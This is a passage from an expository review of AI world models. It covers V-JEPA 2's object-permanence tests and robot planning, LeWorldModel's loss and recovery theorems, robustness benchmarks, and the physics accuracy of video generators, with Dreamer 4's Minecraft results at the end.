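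At the moment the ball disappeared from view, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, that figure was 0%. For a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, the figure averaged 41%. When a box closed over a ball and moved away with it, the prediction did not include the ball. Yet the same network scored 84% on IntPhys.

When the encoder received the whole scene, a probe on its activations detected the ball every time, so the encoder did not cause the problem. A faint trace of the ball also remained in the predictions. IntPhys counts any difference between two videos, however small, so this trace may sometimes be enough for a correct answer.

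A plausible but unproven cause is the way the predictor was trained. The hidden blocks usually cover the same part of the picture throughout a training clip, so every frame still shows some of the scene around them. The predictor can often fill a gap from what is visible in the same frame, without using earlier frames. This was especially easy in the test, where everything outside the strip stayed visible. Training hides about 90% of the picture. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much of the surroundings too, one version of V-JEPA 2 kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but two others still lost it almost at once.

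The predictor could learn to remember a ball hidden in a box. After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with boxes, its predictions included the ball in 100% of scenes, up from 5%, and its IntPhys score rose to 93%. But training on scenes without boxes also raised the IntPhys score, even though it did not teach the predictor to remember a ball in a box. A high score on the benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a network represents hidden objects. The experiment also shows that a network trained to predict representations can still learn object permanence. V-JEPA 2's training may not have required much of it, just as the taxi networks trained on efficient routes never had to recover from a wrong turn.

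### Planning with V-JEPA 2

All the tests so far concern a network that predicts video without information about actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) added actions in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with a billion adjustable numbers on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they kept those numbers fixed and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. This predictor estimates the representation of the next camera image from the current image, the position of the gripper and a proposed movement, which makes it a world model in the strong sense. The resulting system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

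To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program then looks for actions that minimise

‖predicted representation − representation of the goal picture‖₁.

The program samples 800 candidate actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, and the program plans again, as in LeCun's Mode-2.

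Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that do not appear in the robot recordings. They compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which imitates recorded robot behaviour, and in one laboratory with a version of Cosmos that generates video of each action's outcome. Each figure for V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo covers 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos (one laboratory) |
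|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75% | 15% | |
| Carry a box to a position | 75% | 70% | |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with four minutes for Cosmos. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that planning with representations takes less computation than planning with generated images. The success rates are less precise. The robot did better at placing a cup than at grasping one, even though placing it requires grasping it first, so chance or differences in the set-up must account for some of the variation. In the laboratory where the two systems were compared, both had a 20% success rate at grasping the box.

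In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems also planned only one action ahead, choosing the movement whose predicted result was most like the goal picture. This is enough to reach for a cup, but it fails when the robot has to move away from the goal first, as the factory cart had to when going around X. For picking up and placing objects, people therefore supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. People thus divided the task into stages, a job LeCun assigns to the upper level of his hierarchy.

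Assran and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The network has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot, often without seeing the robot's base, so they manually tried several camera positions until one worked. Planning further ahead is hard because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate. LeCun had also criticized language models for accumulating errors.

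The newest version, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), released in March, learns from the visible patches as well as the hidden ones. It improved the robot's grasping success by 20 points. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also report significant advances on tasks that need information about every part of an image, such as estimating how far away things are. The network became only slightly better at anticipating actions. When it predicted what a cook would do a second later, its five best guesses included the correct action 40.8% of the time, up from 39.7%.

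### Adding a language model

V-JEPA 2 does not process or produce text, so it cannot answer questions about a video on its own. Assran and colleagues therefore connected its encoder to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process like tokens. They trained the combined system on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. On PerceptionTest, which includes questions about memory and physics, it scored 84.0%, the best result at the time for a model of its size. It scored 44.5% on MVP, which asks the same question about two nearly identical videos and requires both answers to be right.

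The encoder had never seen a caption, yet it provided a language model with useful information about the physical world. A controlled comparison partly supports counting this as a success for world models. With the same language model and training data, V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% across seven benchmarks, while the best of three image encoders, which had learned from captioned pictures, averaged 49.1%. Its advantage was largest on questions about the order and timing of events. But the image encoders process each frame separately, so the gain may come simply from using video. Testing whether predicting representations helped would require comparing V-JEPA 2 with a video encoder trained some other way.

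The language model also uses only the encoder. It doesn't use the predictor to estimate what would happen if someone pushed the cup, so the combination includes LeCun's perception module but not his world model. Much of the relevant information may be hard to extract. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), simple linear probes on V-JEPA networks gave consistent answers for only 43–48% of MVP pairs, while probes that could compare moments in time exceeded 93%. Probes that powerful may compute part of the answer themselves instead of reading it from V-JEPA's representations, and a language model may do the same.

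The results therefore best support combining the two approaches, as Hassabis favours. The encoder supplies information about motion that text lacks, and the language model interprets the question and probably supplies much of the general knowledge needed to answer it. Assran and colleagues want to connect language to the planner next, so that a person could tell the robot what to do instead of showing it a picture.

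## LeWorldModel and the conditions for recovering the world's variables

*LeWorldModel*, which Lucas Maes, LeCun and three colleagues published in March 2026, describes a JEPA much smaller than V-JEPA 2. The model's encoder and action-conditioned predictor are trained together instead of one after the other. It has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or any indication of the task.

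### A loss with two terms

The encoder turns the image at time t into a list of 192 numbers, z[t]. From this list, up to two earlier ones and the actions taken, the predictor computes ẑ[t + 1], an estimate of the next list. Training reduces

‖ẑ[t + 1] − z[t + 1]‖² + λ SIGReg(Z).

Training on the first term alone would lead to collapse. The second term measures how far a batch of representations, Z, differs from a standard Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. The weight λ is normally 0.1.

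Directly testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto 1,024 random directions. Each direction gives one number per image, and SIGReg compares each direction's set of numbers with a bell curve. This works because, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, a cloud whose projection is a standard bell curve in every direction must be a standard Gaussian.

For each direction, SIGReg averages e^(ith) over the projected values h. For a bell curve this average is e^(−t²/2), and SIGReg adds up the squared difference between the two over a range of t. If every representation has collapsed to zero, the average is 1 for all t, compared with 0.14 for the bell curve at t = 2, so the penalty is large. If half the values are −1 and half are +1, their variance is 1 and VICReg's variance penalty would be zero. But the average is then cos t, which is −0.42 at t = 2, so SIGReg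 still penalises them.

PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learned both parts from pixels, had six such weights to tune. LeWorldModel has one, λ, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on its main test task for any λ between 0.01 and 0.2. Settings outside the loss still matter a lot. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the predictor's activations during training, lowered the success rate from 96% to 78%.

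### One plan from start to finish

The main test task is Push-T, in which a dot on a flat surface has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The program plans as follows:

1. Encode the current image and a picture of the goal.
2. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions, each divided into five blocks.
3. Apply the predictor five times to each sequence, one block at a time.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted representation and that of the goal.
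5. Keep the best 30, and draw 300 new sequences from a bell curve fitted to them. Repeat until there have been 30 rounds.
6. Carry out the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

The program thus compares 9,000 sequences in less than a second. LeCun's 2022 design replans after every action, but the program in these experiments carried out all 25 actions in a plan before replanning. Each attempt lasted at most 50 actions, so the program could make at most two plans.

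### Results on four tasks

The other tasks were Two-Room, where a dot must go through a door; Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose; and OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube. Besides PLDM, the main comparison was with DINO-WM, which trains only a predictor and takes its encoder from DINOv2, a vision network trained on about 142 million images.

LeWorldModel solved 96% of the Push-T problems, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. It also did best on Reacher. DINO-WM did better on the cube task, and both other models did better on Two-Room, the simplest task. *LeWorldModel* suggests that Two-Room images vary in too few ways to fill a Gaussian cloud in 192 dimensions. A linear probe recovered the dot's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, so LeWorldModel's representation did contain that information. The problem may be in the predictions,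 or in the distances between representations, which the planner relies on.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of the tests and added a policy that imitates expert actions without a world model.

| Method | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation | 75% | 84% |

On the cube task, imitation beat planning with LeWorldModel by 12 points. The two best methods both use DINOv2, so the quality of the visual features may matter more on this task than planning. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports that random actions succeed 48% of the time on the same task, which makes a success rate of 72% less impressive.

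LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens. PLDM is about as fast, so the Gaussian term doesn't explain the speed. With the same computing budget, LeWorldModel did much better than DINO-WM on Push-T and the cube task. Training the network to also reconstruct the image lowered its success rate on Push-T from 96% to 86%, which gives some support to LeCun's objection to predicting pixels.

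Linear probes' predictions from the Push-T representations correlated at 0.97 with the dot's true position, 0.99 with the block's position and 0.90 with the block's angle. For the cube, the correlation was 0.997 for position but only 0.06 for rotation about the vertical axis, and a nonlinear probe raised the correlation for rotation to 0.16. DINO-WM and PLDM also did badly on the cube's rotation.

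The network's surprise rose significantly when objects teleported in all three tasks tested, but a change of colour produced no significant rise. This fits the probe results, since teleporting changes object positions, which the network encodes well.

### The recovery theorem

A successful probe shows that a representation contains a variable, perhaps mixed with others. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) asked when training is guaranteed to recover the variables themselves. They studied LeJEPA, which has no predictor and no actions, and from which LeWorldModel takes its Gaussian term.

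Their imaginary world has N hidden variables z, such as positions and angles. These are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. An unknown and possibly very complicated process turns them into an image. A moment later, their values are

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is new Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value persists. Let h(z) be the encoder's representation of the image that z produces. LeJEPA makes h(z′) and h(z) as similar as possible, on average, while keeping the representations Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible score requires

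h(z) = Qz,

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard results as given.

The main step concerns a single component of h, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its expected squared change from one moment to the next is 2 minus twice its correlation across time, so training favours components with a high correlation. For z itself, the correlation is ρ. For its square,

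z′² = ρ²z² + 2ρ√(1 − ρ²) zη + (1 − ρ²)η².

Only the first term on the right varies systematically with z², so the correlation is ρ². In general, one can split any such component into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, called Hermite polynomials, and the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. If these parts account for fractions w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the variance, the total is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

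The two sides are equal only if the component is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a component whose variance is one-fifth quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, so training would favour a linear one, which has a correlation of 0.9. The components must also be uncorrelated with each other, or they could all copy the same variable. Uncorrelated linear components with unit variance form a rotation of the original variables.

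This argument needs only unit variance and zero correlation in the representation, not a full Gaussian shape, and VICReg's two penalties already aim for both. In simulations, VICReg and SIGReg each recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer SIGReg, although SIGReg did perform better when the hidden variables had more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce.

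However, the world's hidden variables must be Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve, for the representation to recover them without distortion. Klindt and colleagues also considered other distributions, as long as the variables were independent, their distribution stayed the same over time and the noise was additive. The most persistent function of such a variable either always rises or always falls as the variable increases, so it preserves the order of the values. But unless the variable is Gaussian, the function is not a straight line, and the best representation may stretch some parts of the variable's range and compress others.

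### Why a rotation is good enough for planning

A rotation leaves distances unchanged:

‖Qz − Qz_goal‖ = ‖z − z_goal‖.

Therefore, if the cost of a plan depends on the distance to the goal, every plan has the same cost in the learned representation as in the true variables, so the best plan is also the same. The proof assumes that the planner knows exactly how each action changes the state and that rotation does not change the costs.

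Many useful costs don't meet that last requirement. A penalty for lowering a gripper below a certain height depends on one variable, and an unknown rotation spreads that variable over many components. Designers would need labelled examples to recover it. The guardrails LeCun wants, such as a forbidden zone for the factory cart, have the same problem.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of the Reacher arm, whose state consists of two joint angles. When they sampled the poses from the Gaussian process above, they recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. They then drew straight lines between the representations of 30 pairs of start and goal poses and found the images closest to each line. The arm's path in these images was about as short as the ideal path.

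With recordings of an arm pursuing goals, the paths were longer, and the true angles accounted for at most half of the variation in the representation. The representation still contained much of the information, since a linear probe could recover each angle with an R² of about 0.8 at the best spacing between frames. However, distances in the representation were misleading. Klindt and colleagues recommend training on data that resemble a random walk in all directions. This advice fits the taxi results.

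### Contacts, interactions and unequal speeds

Ordinary scenes violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. The theorem requires each variable to evolve independently, but even for a single ball in flight, the next position depends on the velocity. In Push-T, the block's motion depends on the dot, since the block stays still until the dot touches it and then moves with it. The theorem also assumes that variables follow a bell curve, but the height of a glass does not, because the glass is nearly always on the table or, if it has fallen, on the floor.

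The theorem also assumes that all variables persist equally. Suppose that slowly changing light has ρ = 0.99 and the position of a moving hand has ρ = 0.8. The square of the light variable has a correlation of 0.98, so with VICReg's penalties, a network with two outputs would score best by encoding the light and its square and ignoring the hand. SIGReg rules out that pair because a variable and its square are not jointly Gaussian, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the network will encode the hand correctly.

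Klindt and colleagues reply that variables relevant to a task often combine many small influences, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. They concede that these are "arguments rather than evidence". They also prove that recovery degrades gradually if training falls short of the optimum. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), the mean squared error of the recovered variables is at most

D + (ε + D)²,

where δ is the shortfall in similarity across time, and ε measures how far the components are from being uncorrelated with unit variance. This covers imperfect training in a Gaussian world, not a world that isn't Gaussian. The guarantee also weakens when the world changes slowly, since D is about 5.6δ for ρ = 0.9 but about 50δ for ρ = 0.99.

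### What actions can reveal

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) study a model in which each variable's next value can depend on several other variables and on the chosen action, plus independent noise. The variables need not be Gaussian. They prove that an optimal representation recovers every variable separately if the actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. For d variables, this takes 2d + 1 suitable actions, or 21 for ten variables.

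To see why actions help, suppose the variables are a cart's position and how far a door is open. If both vary randomly in the same way, their sum and difference describe the images as well as the originals do, which is why the earlier theorem leaves the rotation unknown. An action that moves only the door changes both the sum and the difference but only one of the original variables, so the original variables describe its effect more simply.

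The training method they derive, A-JEPA, uses mismatched examples instead of a Gaussian penalty, although LeCun prefers to avoid such contrastive methods. In simulations, the average correlation between the learned and true variables rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. A-JEPA also separated the variables better than LeWorldModel and PLDM on all four of LeWorldModel's tasks. On the cube task, PLDM captured the information but mixed the variables together. A nonlinear probe recovered the whole state from PLDM with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's individual components matched the true variables at only 0.485.

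Liu, Huang and Shi then trained the networks on recordings of three types of robot and tested them on two others. A-JEPA's predictions 20 steps ahead kept an R² above 0.90, while those of LeWorldModel and PLDM deteriorated much more. This is encouraging, but each network's predictions were scored against its own representations, so a network could score higher by having representations that are easy to predict. The experiment also did not test control.

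This theorem also has demanding conditions. The image must determine the whole state, which fails whenever one object hides another. In the simulations, removing some of the observed values lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.53. The actions must also affect every variable, but in Push-T the dot's actions in a single step don't affect a block it isn't touching. Because the recovered variables may be stretched, distances can change, so the earlier result about optimal planning does not carry over.

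### Changing the colours

In June 2026, Tech Times reported the recovery theorem together with a benchmark that found current world models brittle. The benchmark is evidently *stable-worldmodel*, which also comes from LeCun's circle. It provides shared code for training and planning, and lets researchers change the colours, shapes, sizes or physical properties of a simulated scene. One of its protocols takes the start and the goal from the same recorded episode, so the goal is always reachable.

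Maes and colleagues changed one feature of Push-T at a time and measured how often planning succeeded.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the dot | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the dot | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
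| Shape of the dot | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The scores without any change are far below the 94% and 92% that LeWorldModel and DINO-WM achieved in the standard test, so these problems must have been harder or different in some other way. Only comparisons within the table are safe. DINO-WM's score fell only slightly under most of the changes, but it was already low without them.

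A new background colour has no effect on how the block moves, yet it reduced LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%. Changing the block's colour more than halved the success rate, although a colour change had not significantly raised the network's measured surprise in the earlier tests. Low surprise at a colour change therefore does not show that a network's plans are unaffected by it. The colours never varied in the training recordings, so the network could not have learned from them that colour doesn't matter.

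The effects were milder with the cube. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* found that LeWorldModel performed fairly well when the cube's colour or size changed, but a new background colour or camera angle brought it close to the 48% that random actions achieve. DINO-WM and a model that represents each object separately stayed near their normal levels under all these changes.

Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors in successful and failed plans, using 256 attempts at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. The errors were larger in less familiar scenes, but at every level the errors in successful plans largely overlapped with those in failed plans. A network's average prediction error therefore does not reliably show whether its plans will work, even though JEPA training largely consists of reducing that error.

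One response is to let the model keep learning while it acts. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that compares its predictions with what happens and makes one small update to the model each time it replans. These updates nearly doubled its success in pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but slowed planning. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) applies a related method to LeWorldModel but takes the task into account when updating the model, which makes sense if prediction error alone is such a weak guide to planning performance.

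### Distant goals and poor searches

The goals in LeWorldModel's standard tests lie 25 actions ahead in a recorded episode, which favours the model because the planner predicts exactly that far. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), which tested V-JEPA 2.1 and other encoders on simulated robot tasks, found that planning with a latent world model works only if the predicted sequence ends near the target. Predicting all the way to the target extended the useful range to at least 20 steps.

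Newer small planners have not solved this problem. *VIScore* (2026) presents VIS-WM, which scored 98% on Push-T, 77% on the cube task and 97% on Two-Room, where LeWorldModel had trailed. But both models' success rates fell considerably as the goals moved further away, and retraining them from three new random starting points made little difference. *LeWorldModel* lists short horizons as a limitation and suggests planning at several levels, as LeCun proposed.

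Some failures come from the planner rather than the world model. DINO-WM and similar models process actions in blocks of five, as LeWorldModel does, and in their training data the actions vary mostly from one block to the next. The usual planner draws all five actions independently, so variations within a block largely cancel out, and the variance of the block's average is only a fifth of that of a single action. The planner therefore tries too few plans that push firmly in one direction.

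*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) tested a planner that makes one decision per block instead. This planner succeeded more often in all nine combinations of model and task in the main comparison, with the models unchanged. An estimated 55% of the reported failures, and at least 38% with 95% confidence, were due to the search. A low planning score is therefore weak evidence that a model misrepresents the world, unless the same model also fails with a better search.

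## Video generators as simulators of the world

A rival approach to JEPAs, which never produce images, is to train networks to generate every pixel of a video. Its proponents expect the networks to learn physics in the process. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which introduced the video generator Sora, called making such models larger "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".

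Sora is a *diffusion model*. During training, a program adds random noise to a compressed video clip, and the network learns to recover the clean version. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps, guided by a text prompt.

This method largely avoids the averaging that LeCun illustrated with a car at a fork. Let the clean value be −1 or +1 for the two roads, and mix it with noise:

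x = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × clean value.

If the noise follows a standard bell curve, the guess with the smallest average squared error is tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²). At τ = 0 the guess is 0, midway between the roads. Halfway through, at τ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.6 gives a guess of 0.83, and further steps take the car to the +1 road. Different starting noise could have put it on the other road, so the noise plays the same role as LeCun's latent variable. His objection that generators use resources on irrelevant details still applies.

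OpenAI's evidence was a set of sample videos. Objects stayed in place as the camera moved around them, a painter's strokes remained on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. OpenAI had not built any knowledge of three-dimensional space into the model. People and objects were often still there after being hidden, "though not always". OpenAI also listed failures, including glass that did not shatter properly and objects that appeared from nowhere.

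Sample videos are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generator shows an apple falling, it may have inferred the scene's dynamics or may simply be following a prompt that mentions a fall.

### Balls, squares and the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used no prompt and controlled all the training data. They trained networks similar to Sora from scratch on videos of a simulated two-dimensional world. In each video, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball fell along a parabola. The network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then compared the balls' velocities with the correct ones.

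The experiments varied the size of the network and the number of training videos, from 30,000 to 3 million. For constant motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 for the smallest network and dataset to 0.012 for a network with 310 million parameters and 3 million videos. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring program alone had an error of 0.010. The same large network had an error of 0.427 at speeds and sizes outside the training range. More data did not reliably reduce this error. As the dataset grew, a mid-sized network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

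Results for new combinations of familiar objects were in between. In a more complicated simulation, a red ball and four of eight kinds of object fell and collided, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten for testing. When they trained a network on six of the others, people judged 67% of the videos it generated for the test combinations physically implausible. With 30 training combinations the figure was 18%, and with 60 it was 10%. The number of training videos grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

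Further tests suggested that the networks were imitating similar training examples. A network trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball slow or fast. When the gap between the training speeds was narrow enough, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Another network, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast one moving right than to a fast one moving left, so the network must have matched examples by something other than closeness in velocity.

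In one training set, every ball was red and every square was blue. In all 1,400 tests, the network changed blue balls into squares and red squares into balls as soon as the supplied frames ended. Kang and colleagues put other pairs of properties in conflict and found that the networks were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and then shape. The training videos were consistent with both the rule that blue things are square and the rule that objects keep their shape, but the network broke the second rule to follow the first.

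Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone is not enough for video generators to discover physical laws. They have good evidence for this in their own networks, but those networks were trained only on simple simulated shapes, and the experiment is now two years old. A commercial generator has been trained on footage of balls of many colours moving at many speeds, so far fewer situations lie outside its training range.

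### Veo 3 and its untrained abilities

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Google's video generator Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. They ran each of 62 tasks twelve times and judged the results themselves. Some tasks tested perception, such as outlining objects. Others tested physics, such as whether something floats or burns, how air resistance slows a fall, and which objects can be removed from a pile without the rest collapsing. They counted any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a generous standard.

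"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" reports systematic measurements of seven more tasks. In one, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall, and a program checked its path. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3.

The ten attempts matter. If every maze were equally hard and each attempt succeeded with probability p, then

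1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78,

which gives p ≈ 0.14 for Veo 3, and about 0.015 for Veo 2. Mazes differ in difficulty, so the true averages are probably somewhat higher. Still, a single attempt by Veo 3 may well have failed more often than not. Extra attempts are useful when a program can pick out the good one, as it can for a maze.

Other results were mixed. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the correct number within ten attempts up to 93% of the time, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. In visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size but did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations. Changing the wording of the prompt shifted its success rate at completing symmetrical patterns by 40 to 64 percentage points. It also failed to fold laundry and to move a sofa between rooms through a small door.

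A language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it, and this may also explain some of the successes. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the image alone. They did not measure performance on physics, which they left to existing benchmarks.

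### Measuring the physics

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most informative current benchmark. The researchers gave eight generators a starting picture and a prompt for each of 40 simple experiments, then measured the results with tracking software. They mostly tested ratios, so they didn't need to know the scale of the picture or the speed of the film. A ball thrown at 45° with speed v rises to v²/4g and lands at a distance of v²/g, so its height should be a quarter of its range, whatever v and g are.

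Each video's score is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P,

where P measures the physics and C, which a language model with vision assigns, measures whether the objects and events stay consistent and visible. If C is below 80, P counts as zero. A flawless-looking video with entirely wrong physics therefore scores 15. Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, came first with an average of 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9. The weakest model scored 18.8.

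| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 33.7 |
| Pendulum, small swings | 82.6 | 51.4 | 41.7 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 26.6 |
| Thrown ball | 29.1 | 39.0 | 17.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
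| Floating ice with a stone in it melts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

The models did badly on free fall and collisions, the kind of motion that Kang and colleagues' much smaller networks had reproduced almost perfectly within their training range. All the free-fall videos passed the consistency check, so the low average reflects the physics score, which was only about 15. The test is whether distance grows with the square of time, which a uniformly slowed fall would pass, so slow motion does not explain the low score.

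In one of the two ice experiments, plain floating ice melts and the water level stays the same. In the other, the ice contains a stone, and the level drops because the stone stops displacing its own weight of water once it sinks. Seedance 2.5 did very well on the first experiment but scored zero for physics on the second. A heuristic that always keeps the water level constant would produce the same results, but four videos per experiment are too few to show that Seedance 2.5 uses one.

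Gao and colleagues also ran their software on 480 animations with correct physics. The average score was 97.5, so the low scores are not simply measurement errors. Generated videos are messier, though, and when the software ranked pairs of them, it agreed with a human judge 52% of the time, compared with 57% between human judges.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between visual plausibility and physical accuracy. Working from text, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 for following the prompt but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, the best result of six models. In a comparison of grading methods, a language model that judged the physics directly gave full marks 74% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings (0.14, compared with 0.84 for physical measurements), so high physics scores from such judges deserve little trust.

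Neither benchmark included a generator from Google or OpenAI, but *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Sora 2, which came fifth of six. The benchmark compares generated videos with films of 66 real experiments. It corrects an earlier version in which 69 of 198 prompts were unclear. Rädsch and colleagues want a prompt to give the set-up and the trigger but not the outcome, which also addresses the worry about the apple. Better prompts raised Sora 2's score considerably, in large part because it stopped moving the camera.

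Video generators have improved since the first Sora. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent generators as markedly better than those in the original Physics-IQ study. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports ByteDance's own ratings for physical phenomena on a scale from 1 to 5: 3.31 for Seedance 2.0, 1.92 for its predecessor, 2.77 for Sora 2 Pro and 2.33 for Veo 3.1.

### Worlds that respond to actions

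A generator that only continues a scene has no input for an intervention, and neither did Kelvin's tide predictor. Interactive simulators come closer to world models in the strong sense because they generate each frame from the previous frames and the user's latest action. Ideally, they do this fast enough for someone to play them like a video game.

Google DeepMind's Genie series is the best-known example. The first Genie had to infer actions from game videos that did not record them. Genie 3 can generate many kinds of scenes, in which a user can move the camera and press a single, general-purpose "interact" button. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), also at Google DeepMind, write in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that such models still have difficulty simulating the precise physics of objects and often need many processors to run one scene.

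World Labs' Marble generates a three-dimensional scene instead of a stream of frames. This helps with consistency, because a wall stored in the scene is still there when the user turns back, while a frame-by-frame generator has to generate the wall again so that it matches earlier frames. But the scene only records where things are, not what would happen if someone pushed a glass off a table.

### Dreamer 4

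Hafner and colleagues trained an agent inside a generated world. Their system, Dreamer 4, plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had learned to do this by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game, using only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their actions.

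Training went as follows:

1. One network learned to compress each frame and rebuild the picture from the compressed version.
2. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
3. Hafner and colleagues extended this second network so that it also imitated the players' actions and predicted the rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood.
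4. The agent practised inside the network's predictions and adjusted its actions to earn more predicted reward.

During step 3, the designers rule out the apple problem by denying the part that predicts frames access to the task. Otherwise, it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and show a diamond whatever the agent did.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds and found diamonds in 0.7% of them. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, imitated the same players but had no world model. It made the pickaxe in 11% of games and never found a diamond. OpenAI's VPT, which had imitated about 100 times as much play, rarely got beyond making sticks.

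Dreamer 4 differs from the agent based on Gemma 3 in several ways. The effect of practising inside the world model is clearer when Dreamer 4 is compared with its own version from before step 4, which had learned to predict video but only imitated people. Practice made it more successful and faster, and helped more with items that are harder to obtain. Even without practice, it did better than the agent based on Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 had trained on far more data. Learning to predict video therefore seems to have produced representations useful for acting.

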